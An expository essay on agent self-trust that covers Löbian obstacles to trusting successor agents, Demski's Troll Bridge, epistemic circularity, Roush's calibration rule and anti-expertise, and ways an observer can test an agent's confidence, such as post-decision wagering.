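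This is the clearest case of trust in action alone, because the machine acts as if its theorems were true without having to claim that they are. Weaver's notion of "assertible" differs from what Rogers wanted to assume in that Weaver specifies how the machine can use it, which is what Demski had asked of Rogers.

Weaver finds it much harder to let a successor act on its own, because the first agent must approve every judgement the successor might make. He suggests allowing the successor to think but not act, which turns it back into an assistant. For a successor that must act, he proposes an endless sequence of agents that all use the same system. The first agent must prove a statement in which "it is assertible that" is repeated κ₁ times before the claim that an action will achieve the goal. The next agent does the same with κ₂ repetitions, where κ₂ is one less than κ₁. None of these numbers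 has a definite value, and Weaver calls the system "admittedly nonstandard".

### A theorem that nobody has proved

Fallenstein's post discusses a simpler version of Weaver's idea, in which a program may act if it has proved that the action is safe, or that this is provable, or that it is provable that this is provable, and so on. Fallenstein and Yudkowsky had the same objection. Suppose the assistant also uses this standard and displays every sentence that meets it. When the program sees "valve 7 is safe" on the display, it can prove that the sentence meets the standard with some number of repetitions of "it is provable that", but it doesn't know which number. It therefore can't act on the report, and again seems not to trust a system that reasons exactly as it does.

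Fallenstein then uses a story about a young mathematician to argue that this caution may be right. The mathematician is sure of a theorem because she heard it from her thesis adviser, who uses the same methods of proof and accepts only what the adviser herself has established beyond doubt. The adviser heard it from her own adviser, and so on back through an infinite past. Everyone in the chain has checked that the previous person reasons correctly, but nobody has proved the theorem.

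A chain of trust therefore has to end with someone who did the work. In the sequence of systems T+2, T+1 and T, the chain ends because each system is weaker than the one before. In Weaver's simpler version, the number of repetitions ends the chain without making the programs weaker. If a program sees a theorem displayed with the number 1,584, it can display the theorem only with 1,585 or more. The numbers therefore fall as you follow the chain back, until you reach the program that proved the theorem. Fallenstein accepts that the real world probably has no infinite past, but points out that ordinary mathematics can describe a world that does. A system that accepted the advisers' reasoning could therefore use the story to prove a contradiction.

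The same thing can happen within a single agent. A commenter imagines an agent that is sure of X on Saturday because it remembers being sure on Friday and knows it is rational. On Friday it was sure because it remembered being sure on Thursday. Its trust in its earlier selves is reasonable only if one of them had a reason other than memory. To check this, the agent needs a record of where each conclusion came from, not only a memory of being confident.

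### Troll Bridge

In the cases so far, the agent asks before acting whether its reasoning is sound. In Demski's *Troll Bridge*, the agent reasons that acting would show that its logic is inconsistent. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. In the logical version, crossing for a dumb reason means crossing when the agent's system T is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and staying off the bridge is worth 0. The agent looks for proofs of the form "if I take this action, I will get this payoff" and takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved. It crosses only if it has proved that crossing gives 10 or 0.

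T is in fact consistent, so the bridge is safe. But let φ be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent can reason about itself in T as follows:

1. Suppose that T proves φ, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if T has also proved that crossing gives 10 or 0.
3. The agent does cross, and T can verify this by running the agent's program. T therefore proves that the agent gets −10 and that it gets some other amount, so T is inconsistent.
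4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if T proves φ, then φ is true.

Line 5 is □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, T proves φ, so the agent is certain that crossing would destroy the bridge and does not cross.

The agent derived an instance of the soundness schema from the troll's rule and its own program, without any general confidence in its own proofs. Demski doesn't object to the decision itself, because an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its logic is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. The agent's certainty that the bridge would explode seems wrong, because it reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing.

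An agent with credences should be able to do better. If it gave T a 0.001 chance of being inconsistent, crossing would be worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10 = 9.98. Demski shows that such an agent can still refuse to cross. He considers an agent that is certain of everything it can prove, and that follows this rule:

- If its credence that it will cross is 0, it crosses.
- If its credence that it won't cross is 0, it doesn't cross.
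- Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher expected value, and stays put if they are equal.

The first two clauses are a *chicken rule*, which keeps the agent from proving what it will do. Without it, an agent that proved it would not cross could also prove that if it crossed, the result would be disastrous, since an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. It might then refuse to cross because of that proof.

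The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first clause. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing gives −10 but crosses anyway. It can't have crossed for the expected value, since staying put is worth more. It must have used the first clause, so the troll blows up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing gives −10, so it doesn't cross.

This argument doesn't depend on the size of the risk. If the agent lost only 0.000001 in an explosion, crossing would be worthwhile unless it was more than 99.99999% sure that it would use the first clause, but it would still refuse to cross. Demski also reports that an agent based on logical induction, which faces the problem repeatedly and sometimes crosses at random, can cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, before it finds the proof and stops.

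Readers disagreed about whether the reasoning is a mistake. One reader defended it as sane: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I have proved that I am consistent, so I am inconsistent and had better not cross. Demski agreed that this isn't obviously unreasonable, but compared it to the reasoning of a chess player who sees that putting her queen in danger would force checkmate in four moves. She thinks that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she concludes that she would bungle it too and rejects the winning move.

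Demski later accepted that a foolish-looking move can be a good reason to expect more foolish moves. For example, a player who has blundered several times today should avoid plans that need perfect play. But the inference fails if the move looks foolish only because the player expects to blunder after it. He thought the agent that acts only on proofs might be closer to the sensible player. The agent with credences, however, could cross the bridge as a calculated risk, and its refusal still seemed completely wrong to him.

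Another reader suggested that the agent's reasoning is correct for an outside observer, who knows the program and should infer that something has gone wrong with the agent on seeing it step onto the bridge. The agent needs a different kind of reasoning while it is still deciding, because it is asking what crossing would cause. As in Newcomb's problem, the disagreement is about whether an agent should treat its own action as evidence about something it can't affect. Demski points out that simply dropping the chicken rule would bring back the misleading proofs it was meant to exclude, which are much more common than trolls.

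The agent at the bridge trusts its proofs and does what they recommend, but it can't consider crossing without concluding that its logic has failed. It would refuse to cross however unlikely it thought an inconsistency was, so an observer couldn't use its refusal and the payoffs to estimate how much it doubts its logic.

### Which reading suits which question

Someone deciding how much weight to give a probability that the agent reports should ask about the agent's trust in its beliefs. If a single error would make a plan fail, they should ask about all the relevant claims together.

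Trust in action is the right reading for predicting whether an agent will bind or rewrite its later self. Knowing that the agent thinks highly of its own judgement is not enough, since a causal decision theorist facing Newcomb's problem would pay to bind a later self whose beliefs it fully shares. We also need to know whether the agent requires a proof before it leaves its later self alone.

When nobody has reached a conclusion yet, the question is whether the agent trusts the process that will produce it. Before putting an agent in charge of tomorrow's valves, someone might ask whether it would accept a surprising conclusion from its own method, and for which kinds of valve. An agent that readily acts on every proof it has checked may still be unable to say that it would.

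## What an agent can check from the inside

Before anyone else examines it, the valve agent can count how often it has been right, use the count to correct its credences, and look for conflicts between its beliefs and what it believes about them. It has to do this with the same memory, perception and reasoning it is checking.

### Checking a gauge against itself

Suppose an agent has a gauge that reads either "safe" or "unsafe". The agent knows that the gauge is either good, with 95% of its readings right, or worthless, with 50% right. It takes readings from twenty valves and wants to count how many are right. It has no other way to tell which valves are safe, so it checks each reading against the gauge itself and counts all twenty as right.

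A good gauge and a worthless one were both certain to score twenty out of twenty on this test. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. Here the ratio is 1 to 1, so the score gives the agent no reason to change its opinion of the gauge.

Now suppose an engineer takes the twenty valves apart and finds that 19 of the readings were right. A good gauge would get those 19 right and the other one wrong with probability 0.95¹⁹ × 0.05, or about 0.019. For a worthless gauge, the probability is 0.5²⁰, or about 0.00000095. The result is therefore about 20,000 times more likely if the gauge is good. Even if the agent had started by thinking the gauge was a thousand times more likely to be worthless than good, it should now think the gauge is about twenty times more likely to be good.

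Philosophers call the first procedure *bootstrapping*. Jonathan Vogel and Stewart Cohen, in papers of 2000 and 2002, raised it as a problem for theories on which a source can give us knowledge before we know it is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a doctor who has evidence that he is unreliable. He judges whether each diagnosis was correct by how confident he is in it, builds up an excellent record, and concludes that he is reliable after all. A rule that made him discount each diagnosis for his known unreliability would stop him from building up that record. It is less clear that the rule would stop a doctor who began with no evidence about his reliability.

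Repeating a measurement is more useful than comparing a reading with itself. If the agent reads each valve twice and the errors are independent, the two readings will match 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²) for a gauge that is right 95% of the time, but only half the time for a gauge that is right half the time. So the agent can detect a gauge that is no better than a coin toss without knowing the true state of any valve. But the readings also match 90.5% of the time if the gauge is wrong 95% of the time, and they always match if it is stuck. Similarly, an agent that judges a valve again after forgetting its first verdict has found a fault if the two verdicts differ, but it may have made the same mistake twice if they match.

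The engineer doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose she is right about 90% of valves and her errors are independent of the gauge's. She will then agree with a good gauge 86% of the time and with a worthless one 50% of the time, and 19 agreements out of 20 still favour the good gauge by about 8,000 to 1. Their agreement would be much weaker evidence if she relied on the same sensor as the gauge, because they would agree whether or not the sensor worked.

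### Checking one's reasoning as a whole

An agent can check parts of itself by comparing its memory with a written log, or its arithmetic with a calculator. But it has to use its own faculties to read the log and understand the calculator's display, and there seems to be nothing outside those faculties that it could use to check them all at once.

Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) examines this problem for perception. Suppose you look out of the kitchen window and believe there is a goldfinch outside. To check, I can look for myself or study a photograph, but either way I use my eyes. More indirect arguments also rely on perception. For example, perception seems reliable because it lets us predict events, but we have to look to see whether the predictions came true. Alston calls a source of belief *basic* if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises that come from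 that source. He finds it plausible that memory, introspection and reasoning are basic too. If a source is basic, we can't have any noncircular reasons for thinking it is reliable, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Epistemic Circularity* explains.

Someone might argue from perception's track record that perception is reliable. Each premise has the form "I formed the perceptual belief that there was a tree, and there was a tree." None of the premises mentions reliability, so the conclusion isn't among them, as it would be in a plainly circular argument. But anyone who accepts the premises is already relying on perception in practice. Alston calls this *epistemic circularity*.

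He holds that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. Suppose a perceptual belief is justified if it arises from experience in the usual way and nothing counts against it. Then I can be justified in believing each premise without first being justified in believing that perception is reliable, and I can infer from the premises that perception is reliable by ordinary induction.

One might object that a perceptual belief is justified only if we are also justified in thinking that perception is reliable. Alston answers that this adds a condition for justification, and we can then ask whether we must also be justified in thinking that beliefs meeting the larger set of conditions are reliable. If we must, that adds another condition, and the same question arises again without end. At some point it has to be enough that the conditions hold, so Alston asks why that shouldn't be enough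 at the start.

Still, the argument can't convince someone who truly doubts perception, because that person won't accept the premises, though it can lead someone who already relies on perception to believe explicitly that it is reliable. It also can't give what Alston calls full reflective assurance. If we insist on showing that we are justified in every premise we use, we soon have to assume that we are justified in taking perception to be reliable, which is what we set out to show. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* adds further limits and argues that Alston's view has greater drawbacks than he thought.

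Unlike the agent's useless test of its gauge, the test in Alston's argument can find errors, since he imagines that only 97% of the perceptual beliefs in the record turn out true. It is more like reading a valve twice, or with two partly independent gauges, since touch can correct sight and another person can correct both. But it can't find an error that every later look would repeat. Alston also claims only that the argument justifies its conclusion *if* perceptual beliefs are justified in the way he supposes, and the agent can't use the argument to find out whether they are.

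The philosopher Crispin Wright holds instead that we can be entitled to trust some things without evidence or argument. Every inquiry takes something for granted. If we have no reason to doubt it, and any attempt to justify it would rely on assumptions that are no more secure, we are entitled to trust it. An agent counting how often its predictions came true, for example, may trust its ability to count. It isn't entitled in the same way to assume that predictions it makes with 0.9 confidence come true nine times in ten, because it can look that up.

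Some entitlement like this seems unavoidable. By Löb's theorem, the logical agent can't prove that its own system is sound, so to rely on proofs it hasn't seen, it needs some trust that isn't based on proof. But an agent with a very unreliable memory that sees no sign of a problem would seem to have the same entitlement as an agent with a good memory. The entitlement Wright describes can make it reasonable for an agent to trust itself without making the agent any more likely to be right.

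### Correcting a credence by the record

An agent with an honest record can use it to correct itself. Roush's *Second Guessing* begins with an eyewitness who is 95% confident that John is the murderer and then reads that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. The witness has learned nothing new about John or the crime, but it seems wrong to remain 95% confident.

Let P(q) be an agent's credence in a claim q, and let PR stand for objective probability, which we can estimate from how often such claims turn out to be true. Roush's rule is

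P(q | P(q) = n and PR(q | P(q) = n) = z) = z

If an agent believes that its credence in q is n, and that q has probability z when the agent's credence is n, it should change its credence to z. For the valve agent, n is 0.9 and z is 0.7. Its credence that the valve is safe falls to 0.7, which lowers the expected value of opening the valve from +5 to −5, so the agent leaves it shut.

Roush derives the rule from David Lewis's *Principal Principle*, which requires your credence in a claim to match what you take its objective probability to be:

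1. The agent's credence that the valve is safe is 0.9.
2. When its credence is 0.9, the probability that the valve is safe is 0.7.
3. So the probability that the valve is safe is 0.7.
4. By the Principal Principle, the agent's credence should be 0.7.

Line 3 doesn't follow from the first two lines alone. Line 2 gives a probability conditional on the agent's credence being 0.9. To drop that condition, we need to assume that if the credence is 0.9, the objective probability that it is 0.9 is high. Roush considers this assumption natural, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* suggest that a variation on the Principal Principle would make it unnecessary.

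The rule seems to conflict with the reflection principle for present credences, under which the agent would keep its credence of 0.9. Roush replies that the principle is right only when the agent knows nothing else relevant. Noticing that you are 90% confident is not by itself a reason to change that confidence, but it may be when you also know your track record.

An agent that learns it has been underconfident should become more confident. Its record may differ between levels of confidence, so it may need to correct credences of 0.9 but not those of 0.6. The gauge readings and the age of the seal still matter because they determine whether the agent starts at 0.9 or 0.6. If the agent isn't sure what its record shows, it can average over the possibilities. For example, if it thinks the true rate at which it is right is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.9, its credence should be 0.8, and opening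 the valve then has an expected value of exactly 0.

Adjusting one's confidence to match one's expected reliability doesn't make up for having reasoned badly about the case at hand. In an example from Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, Anton and Ana draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, but only Anton has reasoned correctly. Both then learn that people in their condition are right only 60% of the time. If each simply adopts this figure, both will be 60% confident in their own conclusions, and neither will look more rational than the other.

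Sliwa and Horowitz prefer a rule under which Ana should be 60% confident of Anton's conclusion, because the evidence supports his conclusion. But Ana can't follow that rule, because she would have to know which conclusion the evidence supports, and she got that wrong.

### Treating oneself as an instrument

Suppose I learn that Alice is 90% confident of a claim, and that such claims are true half the time when she is that confident. If I know nothing else about the claim, I should be 50% confident of it. Roush asks us to treat our own confidence in much the same way, and calls this the "Reverse Golden Rule".

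White (2009), in *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, worries about where this leads. Suppose that two inspectors are each right about 90% of valves, with independent errors, and that half of all valves are safe. The first judges that valve 7 is safe, and the second judges that it is unsafe. The probability of these two verdicts is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 whether the valve is safe or unsafe, so someone who knew only the inspectors' verdicts and records would be 50% confident that it was safe. If the first inspector treats himself as just another thermometer, he should apparently be 50% confident too, unless he already had a reason to consider himself the better judge. White then suggests, on probabilistic grounds, that our predicament as thermometers might not be as bad as it seems.

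Roush doesn't think that the inspectors must always compromise. The first inspector can't combine their records by giving a probability of 0.9 both to his own verdict that the valve is safe and to his colleague's that it is unsafe. He needs to know more, such as who is usually right when they disagree. If he has been right in eight of their last ten disagreements, he has a reason that an outsider would accept for favouring his own verdict.

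In *Not just a truthometer*, David Enoch rejects the comparison with instruments. He argues that I can't simply treat myself and my colleague as two dials, because I am the one reading them. Even my opinion of my colleague's reliability depends partly on how often I think he has been right. *When Self-Trust and Peer-Trust Collide* presents Enoch's argument as the most compelling defence of the view that we should trust ourselves more than an equally good judge who disagrees with us, unless something specific counts against us, such as being drunk. But it rejects this view as a general principle.

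Enoch is right that the inspector has to use his own judgement to read any record, but it doesn't follow that the disputed verdict deserves extra weight because it is his. If he counted his colleague as wrong whenever they disagreed, he would have a perfect record in their disagreements, by the same method that gave the gauge twenty out of twenty.

*Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* raises a more technical difficulty. When we learn that an ordinary instrument is no better than chance, we can undo its effect on our beliefs. If you were 80% confident that a wall was red before you saw it, and you learn afterwards that your colour vision is no better than a coin toss, you should go back to 80%. Suppose a cargo pilot starts out 50% confident that she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. She studies the dials and correctly becomes confident that she does. Ground control then tells her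 that she has been short of oxygen, and that pilots in this condition do no better than chance at interpreting such readings. It seems she should go back to 50%.

*Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* points out, however, that before take-off she would have considered it very likely that there was enough fuel, given those dial readings. She also wouldn't have thought that the state of her brain during the flight made any difference to how much fuel the readings indicated. So if she updates those credences in the usual way on everything she has learned, she should stay confident. Her only evidence about the wall was that it looked red, which is no more reliable than her eyesight, but the dial readings support her conclusion about the fuel whether or not she is fit to see that they do.

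The paper argues that treating the pilot's reasoning as an instrument can't remove this conflict as long as her doubt is about what it is rational to believe on her evidence. It suggests that we stop describing the doubt that way. The valve agent seems to lose little by this change, because its record shows how often valves turned out to be safe, and it can use that figure without judging which of its inferences were rational.

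The comparison with an instrument fits best when an agent no longer has its evidence. If an agent finds a credence of 0.9 in its memory but no record of how it got there, it can use that number only as it would use an instrument's reading. Lasonen Aarnio argues more generally that learning what we think about a matter can be evidence about that matter, because we don't have perfect access to our own states of mind.

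### Whether to correct the correction

After the correction, the agent has a credence of 0.7. Suppose it looks up its past predictions made with credence 0.7 and finds that only 55% of them came true. If the agent applied the rule again, its credence would fall to 0.55, and it would then have to check its past predictions at that level. Roush grants that the rule seems to recommend an endless series of corrections, like the doubts of people who can't stop second-guessing themselves.

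She replies that the second look-up uses the wrong cases. Those past 0.7s were first impressions, whereas this one is a correction from 0.9, so the agent should look at cases in which it made the same correction. If there are no such cases, it should stop at 0.7. If there are twenty and only twelve of those valves were safe, it has new evidence and should go down to 0.6. To check that figure, it would need cases in which it went from 0.9 to 0.7 and then to 0.6.

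Each of these classes is smaller than the last, so the agent will soon run out of evidence, perhaps after a single correction. According to Roush, chronic second-guessers go wrong by thinking they are asking the same question every time.

Running out of evidence is a good reason to stop correcting, but it doesn't show that the last correction was right. An agent with no past corrections has to keep its 0.7 without testing it. It may also have defined the first class badly, for example by mixing wet valves with dry ones.

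### Believing that one is wrong

An agent without a record can still check whether its opinions about itself fit its other opinions. Roy Sorensen calls someone an *anti-expert* about a claim if they believe it and it is false, or don't believe it and it is true. Other people can easily believe this of you, but you can't believe it of yourself if you are consistent and know what you believe. Suppose you believe that valve 7 is safe. You know that you believe this, so to think you are an anti-expert about it, you would also have to believe that the valve is unsafe. If you don't believe that it is safe, you know that too, so to think you are an anti-expert, you would have to believe that it is safe.

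Every agent is an anti-expert about the earlier claim "my credence in this sentence is below 0.5," if we count a credence of 0.5 or more as belief.

Andy Egan and Adam Elga extended Sorensen's point to credences in 2005. Suppose an agent is 99.5% confident that a valve is safe and knows this. It must then give a probability of 0.5% to "I am more than 99% confident, and the valve is unsafe", because it is certain of the first half. It can't coherently put the chance of such a mistake at 5%, even though that would be a modest admission. The result holds approximately for an agent that knows its credences well but not perfectly.

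Egan and Elga conclude that you should never believe yourself to be an anti-expert. If you get strong evidence that you are one, you should change your opinion about the valve until the evidence no longer applies to you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this leaves you without a reason for the change. You may believe that you were an anti-expert, but that is no reason to revise what you think now unless you suspect that you still are one.

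The same difficulty arises in their example of a man whose memory is getting worse. He is sure that a student is called Sarah, and then he hears someone call her Kate. Suppose he is twenty times more likely to hear this if her name isn't Sarah than if it is. If he began with a credence of 0.99, he should now be about 83% confident that she is Sarah. If he had already lowered his credence to 0.90 because of his memory, he should be only about 31% confident. This difference shows why it matters to take his bad memory into account, but it doesn't explain how news about his memory can justify lowering his credence from 0.99 to 0.90.

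Roush proposes a way for an agent to doubt its own calibration without being incoherent. The agent can say, "I am 90% confident, and claims I believe with 90% confidence are true 70% of the time." It would be incoherent to say "I am 90% confident, and I am also 30% confident that I am wrong", because both halves are about the agent's credences. In Roush's version, the second half is about an objective probability, and the laws of probability don't require an agent's credences to match objective probabilities. The Principal Principle does require this, and the agent violates it, so the agent has a reason to revise its credence and can do so from a coherent starting point.

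The solution works only if the agent is slightly unsure or slightly wrong about its own credence. If it were certain both that its credence was 0.9 and that its rate was 0.7, it would have nothing left to learn from these facts, yet the rule would still require its credence to be 0.7 when it was 0.9. Roush therefore denies that rationality requires perfect knowledge of one's own credences. In her view, what one believes is an empirical matter, like how many people have swine flu.

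### Mistakes about what rationality requires

An agent can also be wrong about how it should reason. Suppose a respected teacher has told it that after ten safe valves in a row, an unsafe one is due. This is the gambler's fallacy, because the valves are independent. Was the agent irrational to believe the teacher, or just unlucky to have been taught badly?

Titelbaum argues in *Rationality's Fixed Point* that mistakes about the requirements of rationality are themselves mistakes of rationality. He calls this the *Fixed Point Thesis*. In most matters, misleading evidence can make it rational to believe something false. Titelbaum thinks this can't happen with beliefs about the requirements of rationality, as long as they concern something one could know without experience. An agent that is wrong about which requirement is written on a napkin because it misread the handwriting hasn't been irrational.

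Titelbaum argues from the premise that *akrasia* is irrational. Akrasia here means holding a belief while also believing that it is irrational to hold it. In the simplest case, suppose that rationality requires you to believe that the valve is safe but permits you to believe that this belief is irrational, and suppose you hold that second belief. If you also believe that the valve is safe, you are akratic. If you don't, you violate the requirement. You are irrational either way, so rationality can't have permitted the second belief.

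Titelbaum defends the idea that rationality forbids particular beliefs, as well as inconsistent combinations of them, by pointing out that we already accept something similar in logic. Suppose an agent is allowed to be less than certain that if all humans are mortal, then Socrates is mortal. We may then also have to let it be more confident that all humans are mortal than that Socrates is, although Socrates is human. So if we don't require the agent to be certain of such logical truths, we give up some of the demand for consistency too.

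Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Allen Coates, reject his premise. They argue that a rational requirement still applies even if you have evidence that you failed to meet it. On this view, the pilot should keep believing that she has enough fuel, because the dials do support that belief, and should also believe that her evidence may not support it.

Horowitz has shown how strange this would be. If the pilot is confident that she has the fuel, and also that her evidence doesn't support this, she has to conclude that she reached the truth by luck. If the lack of oxygen made her confident, she should be glad of it. If she reasoned like this on many flights, she could build up a record of lucky successes and decide that she was reliable after all, like the doctor who marked his own diagnoses. This makes akrasia hard to accept as a settled state, though perhaps not as a brief one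 while the pilot works out what to do.

Even if Titelbaum is right, his thesis does little to help an agent check itself. The agent that believes its teacher reasons as it was taught, so it isn't akratic. Neither is an agent that knows the valves are independent and reasons accordingly. The thesis implies that the first agent is irrational, but neither agent can tell which one it is by comparing how it reasons with how it thinks it should reason.

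### How a bad judge would do

Imagine an agent that gives a credence of 0.9 to every verdict it reaches, although only half its verdicts are right. Half of all valves are safe, so it does no better than a coin toss. Here is how it would do on each check:

| Check | Kind of trust it bears on | Would the bad judge pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Record marked by its own verdicts | None | Yes, with a perfect score |
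| Record marked by an independent engineer | Trust in the process, for similar cases | No |
| Correcting its credences by the engineer's record | Trust in its beliefs | Yes, once it has lowered its 0.9s to 0.5 |
| Consistency between its beliefs and its beliefs about them | Trust in its beliefs, but only whether it is coherent | Yes |

The bad judge would do harm by correcting its credences against the record it had marked itself. In that record, every claim it held with credence 0.9 is marked true, so Roush's rule would raise those credences to 1. Roush expects her rule to help only agents with sound beliefs about their own reliability.

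If the bad judge used the engineer's record instead, its credences would fall to 0.5, and half the claims it held at that credence would be true. It could then trust its credences and would rightly leave every valve shut, since opening one would be worth −15. But it still couldn't tell a safe valve from an unsafe one. So an agent's beliefs can become trustworthy in this way while the process behind them remains as poor as before.

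The bad judge passes the consistency check without correction. It knows its credence is 0.9, puts the chance that it is wrong at 0.1, and thinks its method is the one rationality requires. A method can have this kind of consistency, like immodesty, without being accurate.

None of these checks directly tests whether the agent can trust its own actions. If the agent must decide about a valve now, its corrected credence and the payoffs are enough to determine what it should do. But if it is deciding tonight whether to leave the panel unlocked, its record helps only if it will judge valves the same way tomorrow, and it can't tell from the record whether it will still want the same things.

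## What an observer can check from the outside

An engineer can take valves apart to find out how often the agent is right about them, and so how far it deserves trust. It is harder to establish whether the agent trusts itself. She could ask it, but a committee's stated policy may differ from what it does, and a program may report a credence of 0.9 that has no effect on its actions.

An outside observer has some advantages over the agent. She can reason in a stronger theory than the agent's, examine or alter its workings, and control the choices it faces.

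### A proof from a stronger theory

By Löb's theorem, the agent's system T can prove "if I prove φ, then φ is true" only if it already proves φ. The theorem doesn't limit what other systems can prove about T. Suppose that T is Peano Arithmetic and the observer reasons in ZF, the standard set theory. ZF treats the natural numbers as a set, which lets her define what it means for a sentence of arithmetic to be true. She can then argue as follows:

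1. The axioms of T are true. Those about addition and multiplication state simple facts about numbers. The induction axioms hold because, in ZF, every property that T can express picks out a set of numbers.
2. T's rules of inference never lead from true sentences to a false one.
3. Every line of a proof in T is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by these rules, so every line is true, including the last.

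Whatever T proves is therefore true. The observer can conclude, as the agent couldn't, that if the successor has found a proof in T that a valve is safe, the valve is safe, as long as any measurements that T takes as axioms are correct. She can also prove that T is consistent and that the troll will let the agent cross the bridge, although the agent is certain that crossing would destroy it.

The value of an observer's proof in ZF that Peano Arithmetic is sound depends on her reasons for accepting ZF, since she can't prove in ZF that ZF is sound. The proof would hardly reassure someone who doubted Peano Arithmetic, because ZF proves all the same theorems about numbers and more. She could even prove each instance of T's soundness schema in one line by reasoning in T+1, which has those instances as axioms.

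Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1936 that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Most of his methods were weaker than Peano Arithmetic, but he added one strong principle, which rules out endless descent through certain infinite ordinals. So the observer needs an assumption that the agent lacks, but her theory doesn't have to be stronger in every respect. Gentzen's conclusion is also weaker than the observer's, because a consistent system can still prove falsehoods.

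These proofs show that the agent's beliefs deserve trust, provided that its program really follows T. They don't show whether the agent trusts itself.

### Changing a credence and watching the valve

If the observer can inspect and change the agent's internal state, she can test whether its credences govern its actions. Suppose she finds where the program stores its credence of 0.9, changes it to 0.7, and runs the program again. Opening the valve is worthwhile only above 0.8, so an agent that acts on its credence will now leave it shut. If the agent still opens the valve, the 0.9 wasn't what made it act.

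This test works only if the observer knows what she has changed. In a hand-written program, a label may identify the stored number, but in a brain or a neural network she has to infer which activity represents confidence, and changing it may affect other things too. With most agents she has to rely on behaviour, and four kinds of offer are particularly useful.

### Betting on one's own answer

The observer can test whether the agent trusts an answer it has just given by asking it to bet on that answer. Betting is an action, though, so the result can mislead her about the agent's trust in its belief if something else affects how it bets.

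Persaud, McLeod and Cowey (2007), in *Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness*, used such bets to study whether people know what they have perceived. Participants made a decision, such as whether a stimulus had appeared, and then bet a small or large amount that they were right. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, a review of ways to measure experience, explains that if people decide correctly more often than chance but bet no more on right decisions than on wrong ones, they seem to be unaware that their decisions are right.

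The best-known participant was GY, who had blindsight. Brain damage had left him reporting that he saw nothing in part of his visual field, yet he could often tell whether something had appeared there. He was right about 70% of the time but bet high on only about half of his correct answers. He apparently didn't trust the process behind his answers, even though it was fairly good.

Persaud and his colleagues argued that money gives people a reason to use knowledge they would otherwise keep to themselves because they aren't sure of it. But in a bet at even odds, anyone who cares only about average winnings should choose the large stake whenever they are more than 50% confident. With two possible answers, nobody should be less than 50% confident in the one they chose, because they could have chosen the other. So the small stake is never better on average, and a participant who chooses it must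 care about something besides average winnings.

*Awareness, loss aversion, and post-decision wagering* (Schurger and Sher, 2008) proposes that low wagers can result from *loss aversion*, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Suppose an agent is 65% sure that it is right, and losses count double for it. At even odds, a stake of s is worth 0.65s − 0.35 × 2s = −0.05s to the agent, so if it has to stake either 1 or 10, it will choose 1.

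| Agent | Value of a stake of 1 | Value of a stake of 10 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% sure, losses count once | +0.30 | +3.00 | 10 |
| 65% sure, losses count double | −0.05 | −0.50 | 1 |
| 48% sure, losses count once | −0.04 | −0.40 | 1 |

An observer who ignores loss aversion will take the second agent for someone like the third, who thinks it is probably wrong. Offering other stakes on the same answer won't help her. Let p be the agent's credence, and let λ be the number of times more a loss counts than an equal gain. The agent accepts a bet that wins g or loses l when

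g / l > λ(1 − p) / p

The right side of the formula is about 1.08 for both the second and third agents, so they accept and refuse the same bets. Under the formula, an agent accepts an even bet only if p is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 2/3 when losses count double. The second agent's p is just below 2/3.

*Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* reports a perception experiment that varied the payoffs separately from the visibility of the stimulus. Loss aversion affected how well people bet even when the stimulus was equally visible. Most of the effect came from a change in how sure people had to be before betting high.

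Another study, *Paradoxical Interaction between Ocular Activity, Perception, and Decision Confidence*, tried to counter loss aversion by telling participants that they could always bet high but should avoid always betting low. It also scored their bets by how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. The score takes the proportions of right and wrong answers that got a high bet, converts each to a position on the normal curve, and subtracts the value for wrong answers from the value for right ones. Someone who bets high on 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones scores about 1, and so does a much more cautious person who bets high on 50% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones.

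The score removes the effect of general caution, but it also misses much of what we wanted to know. For example, a person who bets high on every answer scores 0, even though they show great trust in those answers.

The observer could instead measure λ with bets on a fair coin and use it to correct her estimate, but a λ from one set of bets may be wrong for another. Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, showed that loss aversion depends on the range of gains and losses people see. In four experiments, they produced loss aversion, its absence and its opposite.

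An observer can keep loss aversion from distorting her estimate of an agent's confidence by offering it a choice between two bets. Each bet wins or loses 10, but one depends on whether the agent's answer is right and the other on a wheel with a known chance q of winning. Loss aversion affects both bets equally, so the agent should bet on its answer exactly when p, its credence that the answer is right, is above q. If it switches to the wheel when q passes 0.65, its credence is 0.65. This still assumes that the agent has no general preference for known odds and doesn't enjoy betting on itself.

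### Declining a question

An agent can also show doubt by refusing to answer, and an animal can do this without understanding a question about confidence. Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, showed monkeys a picture and tested after a delay whether they could pick it out from several others. On some trials they could decline the test before seeing its pictures, and on the rest they had to take it. A correct answer earned a favourite food, a wrong one earned nothing, and declining earned a less preferred food.

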